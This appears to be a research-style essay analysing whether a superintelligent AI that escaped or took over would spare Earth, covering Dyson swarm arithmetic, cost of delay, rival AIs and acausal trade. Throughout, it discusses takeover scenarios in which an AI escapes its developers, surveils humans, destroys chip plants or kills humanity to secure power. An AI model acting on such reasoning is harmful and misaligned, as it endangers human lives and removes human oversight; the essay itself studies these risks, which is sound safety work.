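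He also finds that each extra gram of collector adds very little once a swarm uses about 10 percent of the starlight. An AI that got steeply diminishing returns from more energy might stop there, in which case Earth would lose about a tenth of its direct light. An AI with an unbounded goal would keep going as long as a new collector gathered more energy than it took to build.

Armstrong and Sandberg's results also suggest that an AI that wanted the Sun only for launching probes could leave Earth 99 percent of its sunlight. They calculate that the full swarm would need at most six hours to power probes to every galaxy within reach, if each probe delivered a 30-gram machine that could copy itself. A swarm one-hundredth the size could do the same in 25 days. But with 500-tonne machines, the launches would take the full swarm between 750 and 11,400 years. And an AI that can always use more energy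 would still have a use for the Sun after the last launch, because the machines that stayed behind could run on its light.

### How large a gap Earth would need

Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky uses this figure as the share of sunlight a superintelligence would give up if it left a gap for Earth in a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun.

A hole of that size would be far too small. The figure counts only the light that hits Earth, and a hole sized to let through just that light would work only if the Sun were a point. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the hole would have a radius of about 2,500 kilometers, while the Sun's radius is 696,000 kilometers. People on Earth would see a tiny patch of the Sun's disk through it, and noon would be about 13 times as bright as a night with a full moon.

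For everyone on the day side of Earth to see the whole disk, the gap has to contain every straight line between the Sun's disk and Earth's. Those lines fill a cone that narrows from the Sun's radius to Earth's, 6,400 kilometers. Mercury's average distance is 38.7 percent of the way along it, so the gap's radius must be

696,000 × 0.613 + 6,400 × 0.387 ≈ 429,000 kilometers.

Its share of the sphere is (4.29 × 10⁸)² / (4 × (5.79 × 10¹⁰)²), or about one part in 73,000. That is roughly 30,000 times the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth.

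This gap would have to follow Earth around the Sun. Objects at Mercury's distance complete about four orbits a year, so collectors would constantly enter and leave the gap. Each could turn its edge to the Sun during the crossing, which would take up to seven hours. A broken collector couldn't turn, so the gap would need maintenance for as long as the swarm lasted.

In a cruder arrangement, every collector would turn edge-on whenever it crossed the plane of Earth's orbit, wherever Earth was, leaving a permanent clear band around the sphere. The band's share of the sphere is its half-width divided by the sphere's radius, which is 429,000 km / 57,900,000 km, or about 0.74 percent. Treating the Sun as a point gives only 0.004 percent, which is too small by a factor of about 170.

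The cost also depends on where the AI puts its collectors:

| Distance of the swarm from the Sun (Earth's distance = 1) | Gap that follows Earth | Permanent band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 percent |
| 0.39 (Mercury) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74 percent |
| 0.9 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.06 percent |
| Any distance, if the Sun were a point | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.004 percent |

Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight takes a larger share of the swarm's energy the closer the swarm is to the Sun, which is also where collectors gather the most energy. As a share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, the $77 (one part in two billion) becomes $2.3 million (one part in 73,000) for a moving gap at Mercury's distance and $1.3 billion for a permanent band. He could still afford either, but an AI with only a very weak reason to spare Earth might give up one part in two billion of its sunlight and refuse to give up one part in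 73,000.

### Cheaper ways to light Earth

Nearly all of the light passing through the moving gap would miss Earth, so the AI could catch it farther out. At Earth's distance from the Sun, the light would cover a circle with a radius of about 2.2 million kilometers. Collectors filling that circle around Earth would catch almost all the light that Earth didn't block, and their total area would be about 0.04 percent of the main swarm's. The AI would then lose only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, the figure Yudkowsky started with.

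These outer collectors would receive about 340 watts per square meter on average, a small fraction of what the same material could gather at Mercury's distance. An AI would therefore have reason to build them last. Until then, it would lose the full 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to the gap.

The AI could also use mirrors to keep Earth lit. It could leave a hole in the swarm just 2,500 kilometers in radius and surround Earth with mirrors that turned the spreading light back toward the planet. The mirrors would have to extend about 1.1 million kilometers from Earth, nearly three times as far as the Moon. A single flat mirror in the swarm would waste as much light as an open gap, because the light it reflected would spread out in the same way.

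If lamps lit Earth, the swarm would not need a hole to let sunlight through. If collectors turned a third of the sunlight they caught into power and lamps turned half of that power into light, replacing all of Earth's sunlight would take about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output, six times the share Earth receives now. Lighting only the world's cropland, and only with the colors that plants use, would take about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's output. People might survive with only cropland lit, but forests and ocean plankton would die.

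The question post *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* describes a moderately "nice" AI that leaves Earth alone but turns the rest of the solar system into a swarm. It raises the possibility that such an AI could redirect sunlight to Earth using few resources, and the arithmetic supports this. But every method that uses few resources requires the AI to build and maintain something for Earth's benefit, which an indifferent AI has no reason to do, however little it takes.

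An AI could avoid shading Earth by building outside Earth's orbit. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) concludes that a sphere of solar panels would have to be there to stay cool enough to work well while letting life on Earth continue. He proposes a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, made from 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon. It would turn 4 percent of the Sun's output into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 °C. A complete outer sphere would be deadly, because Earth would sit inside it and absorb its heat, warming by 140 °C according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

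Peters's partial sphere shows that large industry in space is compatible with life on Earth. But an AI that cared only about energy would choose Armstrong and Sandberg's inner swarm, which would supply about eight times as much power from roughly the same mass of collectors.

### Would Earth freeze?

Soares and Yudkowsky seem to disagree about what an inner swarm would do to Earth. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares writes that the biosphere "will freeze over" when the AI wraps the Sun in a Dyson sphere or rips it apart. Yudkowsky writes of a hole that would give Earth some sunlight "not transformed to infrared", which implies that infrared, which carries heat, would reach Earth even without the hole. Who is right depends on where the swarm sends its waste heat.

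Wright, Griffith and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II*, write the energy balance of any large, long-lasting civilization as

*α* + *ε* = *γ* + *ν*,

where *α* is the starlight it collects, *ε* is energy from other sources, *γ* is the heat it radiates and *ν* is energy that leaves in any other form, such as radio beams. A swarm cannot escape this balance by storing energy, because the Sun supplies so much that the collectors would soon overheat and break apart. Computing doesn't use up the energy either, since computers turn all of it into heat. If *ε* and *ν* are close to zero, the swarm radiates as much energy as it collects.

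Wright's formula gives the collectors' temperature as the Sun's surface temperature multiplied by the square root of the ratio of the Sun's radius to the swarm's. At Mercury's distance this is 5,770 × √(0.696 / 57.9), or about 630 kelvins (360 °C), which is hot enough to melt lead but too cool to glow visibly.

If the heat left equally in all directions, Earth would receive the same 1,360 watts per square meter as it does now. The energy would come from a dark patch of sky about 45 degrees across, half the distance from the horizon to the point overhead. Earth would not freeze and might well get hotter, because it reflects about 30 percent of sunlight but would absorb nearly all of the infrared. A rough calculation gives an average surface temperature of 5 °C if the upper air absorbed the infrared and about 40 °C if most of it reached the ground, compared with 15 °C today.

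But the AI might not radiate its heat so evenly. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (2014) describes a swarm that collects energy close to a star and sends it by laser to factories elsewhere, which radiate the heat. An AI that mainly wanted to compute would have some reason to do this, because each calculation takes less energy at a lower temperature, and a colder radiator has to be larger to shed the same heat. If the AI put those radiators beyond Earth's orbit and pointed them outward, very little heat would reach Earth. It might also use some of the energy to launch probes, which would carry it out of the solar system as kinetic energy.

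| What happens to the Sun's energy | Infrared reaching Earth | Eventual average temperature |
|---|---|---|
| The swarm radiates all of it evenly | 1,360 watts per square meter | 5 to 40 °C |
| A third leaves in beams or probes, and the swarm radiates the rest evenly | 910 watts per square meter | −22 to 11 °C |
| The AI sends all of it away from Earth | almost none | about −240 °C |

In the coldest case, the land would freeze within months, but the deep ocean would take far longer. The last temperature is what Earth's internal heat could maintain. Yudkowsky's description therefore fits the simplest kind of swarm, which works near the Sun and radiates in all directions. Soares's description fits a swarm that sends most of its energy elsewhere, or an AI that takes the Sun apart.

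Photosynthesis would stop in either case, unless the swarm let some sunlight through or the AI provided light. Plants use light with wavelengths between about 400 and 700 nanometers. Nearly half of the Sun's energy is emitted in or near that range, but less than one part in ten billion of the radiation emitted at 630 kelvins falls within it. The sky would deliver as much energy as before, but plants would get thousands of times less usable light than on a moonlit night. More infrared would not help, because each photon must carry enough energy by itself to drive the chemical reaction, and these infrared photons carry too little.

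Crops, forests and plankton would die without sunlight, but microbes deep underground and around hot springs on the seafloor could live on, since some of them get their energy from chemicals in the rock. People would run out of food long before they ran out of oxygen, unless they could grow enough under lamps powered by nuclear reactors or the planet's internal heat.

In the comments on Soares's post, Christiano argued that the by-products of rapid industry on Earth are a more plausible and much more important danger than the Dyson sphere. The timing supports his view if industry on Earth keeps growing. With energy use doubling every year, waste heat would reach the 6 °C level in about nine years, while Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would take 36 years to shut out the sunlight. Moving industry into space early would protect Earth from the heat but not from losing its sunlight.

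## The humans and AI developers left behind

Suppose one superintelligence left for space without harming anyone and collected sunlight without darkening Earth. The people who built it would still have their computers, their methods and most of their reasons for wanting an AI. They could build another, and that one might not leave, so the first AI might not want to leave them unwatched.

### Building the next one

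Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes from OpenAI into the woods, runs on a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would consider that a failure and build another AI. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or one of a dozen startups would continue. He adds that some people stop working once they have earned a million dollars, but others, like Elon Musk, do not. On this view, Earth's fate depends on the most acquisitive AI that anyone ever builds.

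An AI that flew to another star would be useless to its makers. They could treat its departure as a setback and try again, but nobody could try again after an AI wiped out humanity. Bostrom calls disastrous failures malignant and harmless ones benign. John Danaher notes in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Bostrom thinks there could be many benign failures.

As developers build more AIs, the chance that all of them leave harmlessly falls quickly. If each new AI independently has a 90 percent chance of leaving harmlessly, the chance that ten all do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The table gives the chance for other numbers of AIs and for a much safer kind of AI.

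| AIs built | All leave, if each has a 90 percent chance | All leave, if each has a 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 percent | 99 percent |
| 5 | 59 percent | 95 percent |
| 10 | 35 percent | 90 percent |
| 50 | 0.5 percent | 61 percent |
| 100 | 0.003 percent | 37 percent |

A hundred attempts might not take long. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky predicted that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If each of the six built two new AIs a year, together they would build more than a hundred in nine years.

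### Why the odds may be better or worse

The calculation treats the AIs' decisions as independent, but the AIs would come from similar companies using similar methods. Suppose those methods give every AI the same chance of leaving, which is equally likely to be 99 percent or 81 percent. Any single AI still has a 90 percent chance of leaving, but the chance of ten departures in a row rises from 35 percent to 51 percent. After ten departures, people could be about 97 percent sure that the eleventh AI would leave too. In the extreme case, where either every AI leaves or none does, the chance of ten departures in a row is 90 percent, the same as for one.

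That would be reassuring if developers kept using the same methods, but a company that had just lost an AI would change its training to stop the next one from leaving. If each change cut the chance of a harmless departure by ten percentage points, from 90 percent to 80 to 70 and so on, the chance of five harmless departures in a row would be only about 15 percent.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect commercial pressure to work against easygoing AIs. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, part of the supplement to their book, they point out that users don't want an AI that is lazy about their requests, and companies don't want one that is lazy about keeping users engaged. Another entry, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, describes how developers could train an AI to be lazier, with practice problems that penalize it for doing too much or persisting too long. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that no AI company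 would do this, because it would make the product less profitable. They think even a giant international effort would achieve only "something like a surface patch", for much the same reasons Yudkowsky doubts satisficing would last.

But customers don't want unlimited ambition either. An AI that kept seizing computers after finishing its job would be as much of a commercial failure as the one in the woods. Developers want an AI that works hard on what they ask and then stops. The solar panel example shows that they won't settle for an AI that does nothing for them. It implies that they will keep going until they build one that takes everything only if training an AI to be both hard-working and obedient is as difficult as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

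People might also stop building advanced AI. An AI that escaped its makers and launched its own factories into space would alarm governments, which might then strictly limit further development. Yudkowsky says a worldwide treaty shutting down work on superintelligence would be an answer, so his prediction applies only if development continues. However, a departure that hurt nobody might just as easily persuade people that escaped AIs are harmless. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* that incentives and coordination problems will lead people to build AI capable of disempowering humanity if they can. Yudkowsky gave an example in a question-and-answer session for the podcast *Bankless* (2023), saying that neither Microsoft nor Google is willing to let the other get ahead.

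Several AIs could exist at once, so an acquisitive one may appear before any other has left. Greenblatt points out that if only some AIs wanted to expand quickly, the expansion would still happen unless the AIs coordinated or the reluctant ones fought it. A first superintelligence that wanted no successors could prevent them, but it would then have to pay attention to what people on Earth were doing.

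### A competitor to the AI that left

A superintelligence would have a selfish reason to stop the humans it left behind from building another. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that humans who had just built one superintelligence could build a second. Humans alone might stand no chance against the first, but the second could be a real problem for it.

The size of this problem depends on when the first AI leaves. If it leaves as soon as it has an 18-megawatt factory in space, a rival that took control of Earth's industry would have a million times as much power. Even if Earth's industry did not grow, the first AI would need 20 doublings to catch up, which would take 20 years at one doubling a year. But an AI that already captured the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, would have about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses now, and could stop a rival long before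 the rival caught up. An AI would therefore be most exposed if it left early, as Svedic expects.

One reader of Soares's post objected that the AIs a superintelligence builds itself are a bigger threat to it than the ones humans build, because they can be more capable and might not share its goals. Someone else replied that it could face both threats. The first reader then allowed that human-built AIs might matter if progress leveled off soon after the first superintelligence appeared, because a later AI could then match its abilities. In that case, the first AI's lead would have to come from its larger industry, which it would lack if it left early.

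### Killing people or guarding them

Soares thinks the easiest way for an AI to deal with this worry would probably be to kill everyone. The two alternatives he considers would leave what he calls "clever antagonists" at the AI's rear. It could build everything it owns to withstand whatever superintelligence humans make next, or it could watch people closely enough to catch every attempt to build one, while they did their best to get around the surveillance.

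Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the economics of advanced AI, replied in the comments that guarding people would take little energy. Several superintelligent AI police for every human would use little compared with the humans' own bodies, and they could also run the humans' habitat and its machinery. Shulman saw no special difficulty in making the guards secure, because they would be copies of the systems that the AI relied on everywhere else.

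His comparison holds if the guards are very efficient. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman considers a world in which AI does the work of top professionals on 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. Five such guards would use 100 watts, as much as the body of the person they guarded. Guarding eight billion people would take 800 gigawatts, about 4 percent of the power humanity uses today.

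Guards running on today's hardware would need far more power. If each used a kilowatt, about what one high-end AI chip uses now, five per person would take 40 terawatts. That is more than twice humanity's total energy use, and an AI that had only just taken over could not supply it. An AI with a complete Dyson swarm would need only about one ten-trillionth of its power to run them.

In the same discussion, Christiano made the broader claim that even a moderately advanced civilization could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being "seriously inconvenienced by humanity". A trillionth of the Sun's output is 380 terawatts, or about 48 kilowatts for each person alive, which would run more than two thousand 20-watt guards per person. But a trillionth of humanity's present income is only about $100 a year by Christiano's own estimate,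 too little to guard the world. His figure is believable for an AI that has already expanded a long way, or as a share of everything it will eventually own.

Christiano accepts that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict. Greenblatt similarly thinks that an AI without total dominance might slightly or significantly improve its chances of keeping power by exterminating most people. The worry about a rival is therefore most dangerous to humans in the years when the AI has the fewest resources for guarding them. After that, guarding people takes a trivial share of its resources. Deaths during the takeover are a separate danger.

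An AI indifferent to human survival would kill everyone if doing so took even slightly fewer resources than guarding them for as long as they lived. Shulman and Christiano therefore don't refute Soares's claim about an AI of that kind. They show that an AI with even a weak reason to keep people alive would not have to abandon it out of fear.

Soares doesn't consider that the AI could destroy human technology but leave people alive, as another reader suggested. Eight billion people without technology would not build a superintelligence any time soon. The reader admitted that this might be just as bad for most people, who depend on global supply chains to stay alive. But the AI wouldn't need to destroy all technology. Six billion people were alive in 2000, when nobody had the specialized chips that now train large AI models. Destroying the plants that make those chips, along with the largest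 data centers, would set AI developers back a long way without starving anyone. It would also involve far fewer targets than killing eight billion people, so even an indifferent AI might choose it as the option that takes the least effort. People could rebuild the plants, though, so the AI would have to keep watching.

### What this leaves of departure

Signal delay would prevent the AI from guarding against rivals on Earth from far away. A signal takes at least 28 minutes to travel from Earth to the middle of the asteroid belt and back, which would feel like 54 years to a rival thinking a million times as fast as a human. To stop such a rival in time, the AI would need guards on Earth or in orbit around it, with the authority to act on their own and enough intelligence to recognize the rival.

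Such a garrison could be small enough for people to live beside. If its guards drew 40 terawatts from solar panels, the panels would cover less than 1 percent of Earth's land, and more efficient guards would need much less. The AI could move the rest of its industry to space, but that would be only a partial departure, unlike Tipler's, in which the AIs "never look back".

Even *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, which predicts an almost complete separation, allows for the superintelligence leaving some kind of guard behind. When readers asked about new AIs, its author answered that the first superintelligence would have no need to interfere with humans unless they tried to build another one to serve them, in which case it would come to see human territory as a threat. The author expects it to keep up "passive monitoring" and to make sure that humans respect the boundaries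 between the two economies. It might also occasionally help with pandemics or climate disasters, because this would take few resources and reduce the risk of desperate people attacking its systems.

One reader inferred that the AI would leave humans alone only as long as they built no more superintelligences, so it would take away any AI that could improve itself into one. People would run the risk of creating a superintelligence and then lose most of the benefit. The author agreed.

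A departing AI would have a reason to leave guards behind unless it didn't mind what humans built next. If it left none, its departure would not stop humans from building a more acquisitive AI.

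## What sparing Earth would cost, and whether a slight reason would be enough

The abundance of space could mean that an AI would lose almost nothing by sparing the people on Earth, though it would not make the AI leave. In the most defensible version of the departure argument, a superintelligence takes over and uses both Earth and space, but keeps humans alive because it has some slight reason to and the loss is so small. This version depends on how small the loss is, and on whether an AI that took over against human wishes would have even a slight reason to accept it.

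### The cost of delay

Yudkowsky counts 800 gigawatts to run the bodies of eight billion people. That is one part in 250,000 of the sunlight Earth receives, which *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, puts at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. If crops turn 1 percent of the sunlight they receive into food, growing enough for everyone takes 80 terawatts. Letting everyone use energy at the American rate of about 10 kilowatts each would take another 80. The total is only about one part in 2.4 trillion of the Sun's output.

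An AI that wanted to reach other galaxies would lose far more by waiting. Space is expanding at an increasing rate, so every year some galaxies become too distant for a probe launched from here ever to reach. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies and loses about three of them a year, or one part in 5 billion. He assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion keeps accelerating, and finds that the proportion is about the same for probes traveling at 2 percent of the speed of light or faster.

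Keeping Earth livable would delay an AI if that required it to hold back its industry. If the industry stopped growing for a month, it would reach every later size a month late, including the size needed to launch probes. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that the delay would be "more like a month than a year". He thought it would be hours or days if takeover happened as fast as MIRI expects. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects a delay of less than a month.

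| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 part in 1.8 trillion |
| 1 month | 1 part in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion |
| 10 years | 1 part in 500 million |
| 1 million years | 0.02 percent |
| 100 million years | 2 percent |
| 1 billion years | 20 percent |

Ord calculated the losses for delays of a million years and longer, and the losses for shorter delays follow from his annual rate. Christiano estimates that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources, which is as much as it would lose from a delay of between two days and five years.

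The delay could be longer if industry grows slowly. Suppose an AI left Earth's industry alone and started again in space with a thousandth of the equipment. It would need ten doublings to catch up, which would take ten months if its industry doubled every month and ten years if it doubled every year. A ten-year delay would lose only one part in 500 million, but that is 120 times the loss from a one-month delay.

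Giving up one star would matter far less to such an AI than even a short delay. If it loses three galaxies for every year it waits, and an average galaxy has 100 billion stars, it loses about 9,500 stars every second. Leaving humans the Sun forever would lose it as much as waiting a ten-thousandth of a second. If it built a Dyson swarm around the Sun and left a gap to keep Earth lit, it would give up only a small fraction of the Sun's light.

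### What the AI might preserve

An AI could keep people alive without keeping Earth as it is. Greenblatt considers three options, and the ones that require the AI to give up less are further from leaving people alone.

| What the AI preserves | Greenblatt's estimate | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, with a livable climate | Under 3 years' delay, probably under 1 | Probably less than 1 part in 5 billion |
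| People, in shelters | Probably under 1 month's delay | Less than 1 part in 60 billion |
| Human minds, as software | About 1 part in a trillion, or less | About 2 days' delay |

To shelter people, an AI could expand its industry at full speed until it could build the shelters, pause while it moved everyone in, and then resume expanding. The oceans outside might boil, which would be a disaster for nearly every other species. One reader pointed out that an AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as it cared about humans would have to give up much more to meet its obligations.

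Storing minds as software would mean scanning people's brains in enough detail to run them on computers. Greenblatt counts this as death if the person would object even after thinking it over. One reader expected most people to choose it once they understood the alternative, while another thought many religious people would rather die. An AI could also store the scans and never run them, which Greenblatt counts as death too. But he expects an AI with any motive to run them would do so, because running a few would take very few resources. In the comments, he also pointed out that the AI would have to gather people up whether it scanned or sheltered them, which narrows the difference in resources between the two.

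The departure argument is right only if the AI takes the option that gives up the most resources, which is sparing Earth itself. An AI might have a reason strong enough to make it put people in shelters but too weak to make it spare their planet.

### A share of everything or a fixed amount

One part in 60 billion is a tiny share of the reachable universe, but it amounts to a quarter of a galaxy, or about 25 billion stars. Whether an AI would give that up depends on how much it cares about people and in what way.

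A reader of Greenblatt's post argued that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of your resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, unless they like variety, rather than spending 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a billionth of whatever it had, even after discovering that it was much richer than it had thought.

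Another reader, commenting on Redwood Research's copy of the post, imagined an AI that loses one point for every human it kills and gains 1,000 points from every star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it 8 billion points, as much as it would gain from 8 million stars. The reader thought that such an AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing anyone. But at 9,500 stars lost per second of delay, 14 minutes would lose the AI 8 million stars. It would let humans keep the Sun but would not wait an hour to save them. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each person at more than three stars.

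For an AI that puts a fixed value on each life, a bigger universe is therefore worse for humans. If a thousand times as many galaxies were within reach, a month's delay would lose a thousand times as many stars, and the AI would have to value each person as much as 3,000 stars to accept the delay. A bigger universe helps humans only if the AI measures its losses as a share of the resources it could reach, or if its returns from resources diminish steeply. An AI with a logarithmic goal, for example, loses the same amount of value from a year's delay however large the universe is.

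Greenblatt accepts that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favor an arrangement that includes us. One reader estimated that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable could instead perform about 10³⁹ calculations a second, more than today's computers could do in billions of years. Greenblatt suggested in reply that humans would not kill a planet of aliens who didn't want to be turned into computers, because people give some weight to what existing beings want. He finds it plausible that an AI would too.

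The same reader replied by imagining a planet of conscious creatures whose greatest wish is to turn themselves and their children into paperclips. Many humans would want to stop them by force. This shows that human respect for others' wishes has limits, but rescuing children from their parents is very different from killing a population to take its planet.

### Concern left over from training

An AI might care slightly about people because of its training, especially if preferences form as messily as Christiano believes. Greenblatt thinks ordinary commercial training could produce a little of the right kind of concern without serious effort at alignment.

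Soares thinks even slight care is almost as hard to achieve as full alignment. He argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that human kindness has many specific details, and that a very different mind would fill them in differently, probably producing something far from what people recognize as niceness.

A reader asked Soares why existing language models, which seem to care about humans more than a little, aren't evidence against this. Soares answered that predicting how a caring person would sound is different from caring. Even if a model did care, he expected it to care about things that go along with human welfare in ordinary conditions but stop doing so when a powerful AI pursues them to extremes. The reader objected that developers also train models to prefer some responses to others, so the models are no longer just predicting text. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that models only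 imitate, but it doesn't show that the preferences would stay close to human welfare in an AI able to remake the world.

Soares worries that an AI that cared slightly about people would replace them with an improved copy. He bases this on a comparison with people who set out to preserve nature but might end up changing it deeply, for instance to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own taste. Readers suggested cruder possibilities, such as an AI that wants human company but settles for a substitute, like a child who wants a pet and settles for a plush toy, or one that runs simplified people who praise its work all day.

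Another of Soares's readers described a kind of concern that would avoid this problem, in which an AI respects the boundaries of any thinking creature it comes across. It would not want to create humans, and it would treat octopus people just as well, but it would leave existing people alone because they were already there. When Greenblatt made a similar suggestion, a critic replied that if anyone had reason to expect an AI like that, the alignment problem would be 90 percent solved. Greenblatt pointed out that humans have some of this respect although nobody aimed for it. The critic thought this generalized from a single example.

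Soares's argument is mainly about what the AI cares about, and it is no easier to make an AI care weakly about the right thing than to make it care strongly. Weakness helps in another way, because an AI may have many weak preferences, and one of them might happen to favor leaving people alone. But one might also favor doing something else with people or their planet. Christiano mentions an AI that specifically wants to turn Earth into a giant data center. A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested AIs that want to make Earth more beautiful, restore its ecosystems, or create plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. If slight preferences decide what happens to Earth, these matter as much as a slight preference for kindness.

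### Payment from aliens

An indifferent AI might also keep people alive because someone else would reward it for doing so. If it expanded far enough to meet an alien civilization, the aliens might want humans alive, out of sympathy or curiosity, but the AI would have to decide whether to spare humans long before it met any aliens.

If an AI with a linear goal thought it had a 1 in 100 chance of meeting such a buyer, the buyer would have to offer at least 25 galaxies to make up for a month's delay. But aliens who controlled billions of galaxies could give up that many as easily as the AI could accept the delay.

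It is harder to say what the buyers would want. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings. One of Greenblatt's readers argued that it would make sense for an AI that didn't yet know its customers to keep recordings, because it could use them to supply nearly any customer, including aliens who wanted a zoo. In this reader's view, only altruists with very specific preferences would insist on people who had gone on living freely the whole time. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people themselves would consider about as bad as death.

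The commenter who imagined the AI with points for stars also doubted that aliens would have the very specific kind of kindness needed to spare humanity, one in which a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for our loss.

### Cooperation with agents it can never meet

One proposal is that an AI might spare people as part of a bargain with someone it can never contact. Researchers call this acausal trade because neither side can affect the other.

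In a thought experiment, two people sit in separate rooms. Each can press a button that takes $1 from them and gives $100 to the other. They can't communicate, but each knows that the other thinks in almost exactly the same way. Each can therefore reason that if they press, the other is probably pressing too. If both press, each gains $99. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since pressing the button doesn't cause the other person to do anything.

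A superintelligence might spare Earth as part of a trade with civilizations it can never contact. Beyond the reachable universe, or in another branch of history if some interpretations of quantum mechanics are right, there may be civilizations that succeeded in aligning their AIs. They might be willing to use a little of what they own in ways our AI would like, provided that AIs in its position spare their makers. Each side would have to predict what the other would do by reasoning alone. A related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), is that an AI should give weight to the values of distant civilizations because its own choice is evidence of how similar minds elsewhere choose.

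Christiano describes a version that relies less on unusual reasoning. A civilization that survived could create simulated AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, then reward the ones that treat humans kindly. An AI that had really taken over could not rule out that it was in one of these tests. If it thought the chance was one in a million and the reward was worth a thousandth of the reachable universe, its expected gain from sparing people would be one part in a billion, five times what it would lose through a year's delay.

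The weakness of this calculation is that it works for any imaginary tester. Someone else might reward AIs for storing humans in perfect condition, or for expanding as fast as possible, and the AI would have to weigh all these possible testers. The commenter with the points for stars added that if humanity fails, it probably fails in nearly every branch of history, which leaves few survivors with much to offer. Christiano complained that Soares and Yudkowsky dismiss this kind of reasoning without giving a plausible argument. Soares answered that ECL had seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he tried to look at it closely, and that he had not yet written up his reasons.

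In the discussion of his post, Greenblatt estimated a 35 percent chance that an AI would care enough on its own to give up one part in 10 billion of its resources, or to accept about half a year's delay. He estimated a 75 percent chance that trade would give it an equally strong incentive, provided that the AI takes such trades seriously and nobody offers more for a different outcome. The reader he was answering put the chance that the AI would care enough at about 25 percent at most, and would have put the chance for trade below 1 percent if they had not doubted their own reasoning.

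If Greenblatt's two chances were independent, the probability that at least one reason is present would be 84 percent. He agrees that they aren't independent. Kindness from an AI and compensation from distant civilizations would both be less likely if humans in control of their own future would not bother to rescue other humans.

### When a slight reason would not be enough

All these estimates of the loss assume a patient AI, one that values a galaxy reached in a billion years as much as one reached soon. If an AI instead valued everything 5 percent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it hopes for by 0.4 percent, about 250 million times the loss to a patient AI. Greenblatt notes that impatience would also make an AI less likely to take over. An impatient AI would have less to gain from a long struggle and would be more willing to accept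 a deal with humans that benefited it sooner.

Competition between AIs could increase the loss from sparing Earth just as much. Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size that double every month, and one pauses for a month to shelter people. Its rival's industry is then twice as large, so the AI that paused has a third of the total instead of half. It has lost a third of what it would have had, while a patient AI without rivals would have lost one part in 60 billion. Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

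The AIs could avoid the problem by all pausing together, and as a group they would lose almost nothing. But as one of Soares's readers pointed out, they might agree on everything else and leave humanity out of the agreement. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, fewer people would die because of races between AIs, and humanity's fate would depend on what the winner cared about.

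Killing people might also help an AI to win or keep power. Ord says a civilization should accept a year's delay if it raises the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. By the same arithmetic, an AI can have reason to commit mass murder. Suppose that killing everyone would raise its chance of keeping power from 99.9999 percent to 99.99999 percent. That gain is worth as much to it as avoiding 4,500 years of delay, so a reason just strong enough to make it wait a year would not stop it from killing everyone. Sparing people therefore sacrifices little only if the AI can almost perfectly prevent them from threatening its power.

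A weak AI would be the most dangerous in this respect. Greenblatt nevertheless found it moderately persuasive that human coups usually kill a small fraction of the population. His critics replied that people who seize a country want subjects to rule, while an AI would not. He answered that some rulers live off their country's minerals and need few of its citizens. Another reader objected that even those rulers fear sanctions if they commit massacres. An AI that didn't need to trade would not fear them. However, killing most people early could provoke a stronger response from the rest, and an AI that was steadily gaining power might prefer not to provoke one.

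One reader worried that an AI could start a nuclear war and rebuild with the surviving robots. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and the reader accepted that their information was out of date. Failed takeovers could also kill many people. The more rogue AIs there are, the more likely at least one would benefit from a pandemic.

An AI might also have a slight reason to spare people but never act on it. Human organizations are bad at pursuing tiny priorities that have little to do with their main work, although Greenblatt thinks a superintelligence running a huge industry would probably do better. A reader suggested that a long plan makes failure more likely because it gives the AI more chances to change its mind. If sparing Earth took 20 separate decisions, and the AI had a 90 percent chance of keeping to its intention at each, it would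 have about a 12 percent chance of keeping to it throughout (0.9²⁰).

### How many people would die

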